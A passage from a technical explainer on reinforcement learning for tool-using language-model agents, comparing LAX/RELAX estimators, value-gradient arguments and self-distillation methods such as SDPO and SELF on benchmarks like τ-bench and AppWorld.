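The last term is a pathwise gradient, so the action must be a smooth function of the weights and some random noise. The score-function and pathwise estimates of the slope of *c* have the same average, so LAX can subtract the first and add the second, and its average stays correct for any choice of *c*. If the substitute is perfect, the bracket is zero and only the low-variance pathwise term remains.

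In the earlier bell-curve example, a program draws a number around θ = 0, the loss is the squared distance to 3, and the true slope is −6. Suppose the substitute measures squared distance to 2.8 instead. Its gradient averages −5.6 however many draws the program makes, and training on it would settle θ at 2.8. LAX, using the same substitute, averages −6, with a standard deviation of 3.2 per draw, compared with 14.9 for the plain score-function estimator.

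Tokens need a further version, called RELAX:

*ĝ* = [*R*(*b*) − *c*(*z̃*)] ∇log *p*(*b*; θ) + ∇*c*(*z*) − ∇*c*(*z̃*).

Here *z* is the smooth quantity from which the token *b* is picked, and *z̃* is a second draw of that quantity, restricted to values that lead to the same token. Only the substitute receives these smooth values. The software receives just the token, so a developer needs only the payment system's response. While the policy trains, a second gradient adjusts the substitute to make the estimate less noisy.

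Grathwohl and colleagues tested the approach on reinforcement-learning problems and on networks with one or two layers of 200 binary variables. A software agent makes thousands of draws in a rollout, and a substitute would have to predict the effects of many of them to reduce the noise much. LAX's formula also includes the reward, so if the verifier wrongly passes $400 refunds, the estimate averages to the gradient of that faulty score.

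*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes a similar correction for simulated robots. The correction adds a term, estimated from sampled results, to the simulator's gradient.

### When a true gradient misleads

Even if engineers rebuilt the software with a slope at every link, the gradient might be of little use. In the noisy pass/fail check from Suh and colleagues, the pass rate rises by 0.24 per unit at a setting of −1, although each trial has a slope of zero. If engineers replaced the step with a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, only 0.24 percent of trials would land on the ramp, where the slope is 100. The rest would still have a slope of zero.

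With unlimited trials, the slopes average to the right answer. But in 78 percent of batches of 100 trials, no trial lands on the ramp, so the estimate is exactly zero with no visible variation. If one trial does land there, the estimate jumps to 1. The standard deviation of a batch estimate is 0.49, compared with 0.06 for the score-function estimator with the same 100 trials. Suh and colleagues use the term "empirical bias" for estimates that look steady but are far from the truth. A wider ramp would make the estimate steadier but would also reward near misses, such as a refund of $39.

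The false steadiness of the zero slopes can also defeat attempts to combine the two estimators. A common rule gives more weight to the estimator that varies less, so it would rely entirely on the one that returns only zeros. Onoda and colleagues add a test that compares the variation in the rewards with the variation in the slopes. If the rewards vary more than the slopes can explain, the trainer falls back on the score-function estimator. With a pass/fail check, all slopes are zero, so the test would normally select the score-function estimator whenever some rollouts pass and others fail.

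Results in robotics are more favourable to true gradients. Onoda and colleagues found that on standard robot control tasks, controlling the gradient's variance was enough and its bias hardly mattered. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) averages the gradient over small random changes near each contact, which kept training stable with realistically stiff contacts. A policy trained this way ran on a real humanoid robot without further training.

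Simulated objects also have a meaningful distance between them. Two objects that don't touch exert no force on each other, so the contact gradient is zero. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) adds an artificial force that depends on their distance, but only when computing the gradient, so the simulated motion stays realistic. A refund on the wrong order also gives a gradient of zero, but the difference between two order numbers isn't a useful distance.

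### Does the gradient already pass through attention?

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) proposes that GRPO already recovers part of the missing gradient. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier parts of a text when it computes the next token, and backpropagation follows the same connections in reverse. In a refund rollout, the gradient from the token "40" therefore reaches the internal values at the positions where the network processed the order details. The hypothesis is that this backward signal approximates the value gradient, the rate at which expected future reward would change if those internal values changed slightly.

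The argument starts with a smooth rollout, in which each action is a smooth function of the state plus noise from a fixed distribution, and the next state and reward are differentiable. The score-function and pathwise gradients then agree on average, and the backward pass computes samples of the value gradient.

With real tokens, backpropagation misses the route through the random draw. Asadulaev and colleagues bound the missing part at each position by

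*C* √(*H* / log |*V*|),

where *H* is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary and *C* depends on the network. The bound is small when the model is nearly certain of its next token. When the model gives "40" a probability of 0.6 and "400" a probability of 0.3, the bound is about four times as large as for a token it chooses 99 percent of the time. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the choice that decides the refund. It also measures the distance to the smooth version of the rollout, and a real payment system does not behave like that version.

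The evidence comes from 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a language model with 1 billion weights, saved at different points of its early training. The task was to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability that the model gave to the correct label, which is differentiable. For each checkpoint, Asadulaev and colleagues multiplied the strength of the usable gradient signal by an estimate of how much reward the model could still gain. This product had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the improvement from GRPO. Combined with the checkpoint's starting reward, it had a correlation of 0.73 with the final reward. They call the experiment partly toy-like.

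None of this makes the software differentiable. The experiment had no tools or database, and the researchers chose a smooth reward so that they could measure the true gradient. Trainers already compute the signal through attention as part of the ordinary backward pass. Each term in that signal contains a token's advantage, so the whole signal is zero in a zero-signal group. The hypothesis might help explain why GRPO works despite giving every token the same credit, but the signal gives the agent no new information about the refund.

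### A teacher that has read the error message

Demonstrations bypass the score, but someone has to supply them. Self-distillation gets its training targets from the model itself. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the method is called SDPO. The model attempts a task, and the trainer then shows the same model the task together with feedback on the attempt, such as an error message. With this feedback, the model acts as a teacher. It writes nothing new, but computes fresh probabilities for the tokens at each position of the original attempt. The advantage of a token is

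*A* = log [π(token | task, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | task, earlier tokens)].

Suppose the payment system returns a message that the refund exceeds the order total. With that message in its context, the model might lower the probability of "400" from 0.3 to 0.03 and raise that of "40" from 0.6 to 0.9. The advantages are then −2.3 and +0.41. Tokens that the message doesn't affect, such as a correct order number, get an advantage near zero. So one failed rollout can indicate which token to change, even if every rollout in its group failed.

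On 131 programming-contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. On problems so hard that the original model had less than a 3 percent chance of solving them in 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

The results for tool use are less impressive. When models had to turn a request into the correct tool call, SDPO reached 68.5 percent and GRPO 67.7 percent with Qwen3-8B, but GRPO led by 65.0 to 62.1 with Olmo3-7B. SDPO also depends on a model that can interpret the feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion weights. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that its advantages give biased estimates of the gradient of expected reward, because the model learns to match its teacher.

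The content of the feedback strongly affects how well training works. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), a separate critic model comments on each step of an attempt. Training on these comments beat GRPO by 16.11 points and self-distillation from a reference solution by 5.27. A reference solution differs from the model's attempt in wording and approach, so it pushes the model to change even its correct steps. GRPO had no access to the critic, so part of the 16.11-point gap may come from the critic's knowledge.

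*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from feedback on KernelBench, a set of tasks that require writing code for graphics processors. A model with 120 billion parameters reached 26.3 percent when its teacher received compiler messages, test results and running times, and 30.4 percent when the teacher received only the prompt. The version with feedback did worse in all three runs, although results varied by about 8 points between runs.

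### Learning from replies without any reward

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies self-distillation to agents that use business tools and simulated apps. Its method, SELF, uses no reward. After each action, the teacher receives the software's reply, and the agent learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The agent also learns to predict the reply, so the tokens that GRPO masks out become training targets.

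The table shows the percentage of τ-bench retail tasks completed at least once in four attempts, and the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, retail | Qwen3-4B, AppWorld | Qwen3-8B, retail | Qwen3-8B, AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.7 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| GRPO with rewards | 33.3 | 28.6 | 39.1 | 32.1 |
| SDPO on replies | 30.4 | 20.2 | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| Predicting replies only | 20.1 | 5.5 | not tested | not tested |
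| SELF | 38.7 | 32.1 | 43.2 | 35.7 |

An agent that only learned to predict replies got worse at its tasks. An agent can predict that the payment system will return "refund issued" without knowing whether it should issue the refund. But learning to predict replies made the teacher much better at using them, and its own success rate on retail tasks rose from 30.1 to 46.7 percent.

SELF beat GRPO in every column, which is direct evidence that an agent can learn from software without a score. It is weaker evidence that rewards are unnecessary, because the earlier AppWorld run gained nearly 57 points from rewards, far more than GRPO did in this comparison. That run used a larger model and a great many rollouts.

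Replies also don't flag mistakes that the software accepts. If an agent forgets to log the refund, no error message appears. In 67.2 percent of the ThinkingBox failures described earlier, the last tool response contained no error. A teacher may still detect that a reply of "$400.00 refunded" doesn't match a request for $40, but only by comparing the reply with the task.

### Teaching an action that the agent never tries

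Rewards also can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* isolates this problem in an experiment where an agent with 35 billion weights orders a logo on a copy of the marketplace Fiverr. After placing the order, the agent should choose the action "done", which ends the rollout, but it sometimes keeps clicking and places a second order. At these moments, the untrained agent gives "done" a probability of roughly one in a million per token, and it never chose that action in 15 recorded cases.

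A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each step and named the correct action. Training on the scores alone never produced the correct action on new rollouts, because a policy gradient can only reinforce actions that the agent samples. The agent instead switched from the harmful click to other clicks and to scrolling. Training the agent to imitate the judge's correction produced the correct action in 100 percent of cases, and combining both signals produced it in 97 percent.

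Less constrained corrections were harder to teach. The agents learned to click the right form field in 71 percent of cases, to click a search filter in 53 percent and to write a suitable headline in 14 percent. Results for the two kinds of click varied widely between training runs. The judge selected the test cases, supplied the corrections and defined success, so these rates measure how well the agents copied the judge.

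The paper also reports tests on whole tasks, which a program scored by reading the database. On a copy of LinkedIn, where the missing action was to write a note, the trained agent completed 8 of 20 attempts and the untrained one 0 of 15. On the Fiverr task, each completed 2 of 5, and on a Shopify form with several missing fields, neither completed any. Agents trained on few examples tended to stop too early, so the developers accepted an agent's "done" only when the judge agreed the task was complete.

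### Where the score still decides what the agent imitates

Many of these alternatives still use the score to select what the model should copy. If any rollout in a group passes, SDPO shows it to the teacher as a correct solution when the teacher reassesses the failures. After 60 training steps on the programming problems, accuracy was 39.9 percent with error messages alone, 42.6 percent with passed solutions alone and 48.3 percent with both. The messages came from the same tests that determined which solutions passed. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model try again after a critique and trains it to give the second answer straight away. It weights each second answer by an advantage, so here too the score affects how strongly the model imitates the answer.

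A false pass can then do more damage than in GRPO. If the verifier wrongly passes a $400 refund, the teacher receives that rollout as the correct solution, and training pushes every failed rollout in the group towards it, token by token. In the earlier example with a true success rate of 2 percent, three quarters of the passes were false, so most of the solutions shown to the teacher would be wrong.

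Giving the teacher the verifier's expected result carries another risk. A teacher given "1042" in the expected records can assign it a high probability before the agent has looked up the order. The agent can't yet infer the number, so it learns to guess. Guo and colleagues found that adding correct answers and success labels to SDPO's feedback lowered the smaller model's retail result from 30.4 to 22.5 percent, below its result without training. They don't establish the cause, but the drop is a reason not to assume that giving the teacher more information improves training.

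SELF avoids these problems during training because it uses no labels. But Guo and colleagues still needed the benchmark's verifier to compare weights for SELF's two objectives. The setting that did best on retail tasks gave prediction a fifth of the weight of distillation, and they could not have identified this setting from the software's replies.
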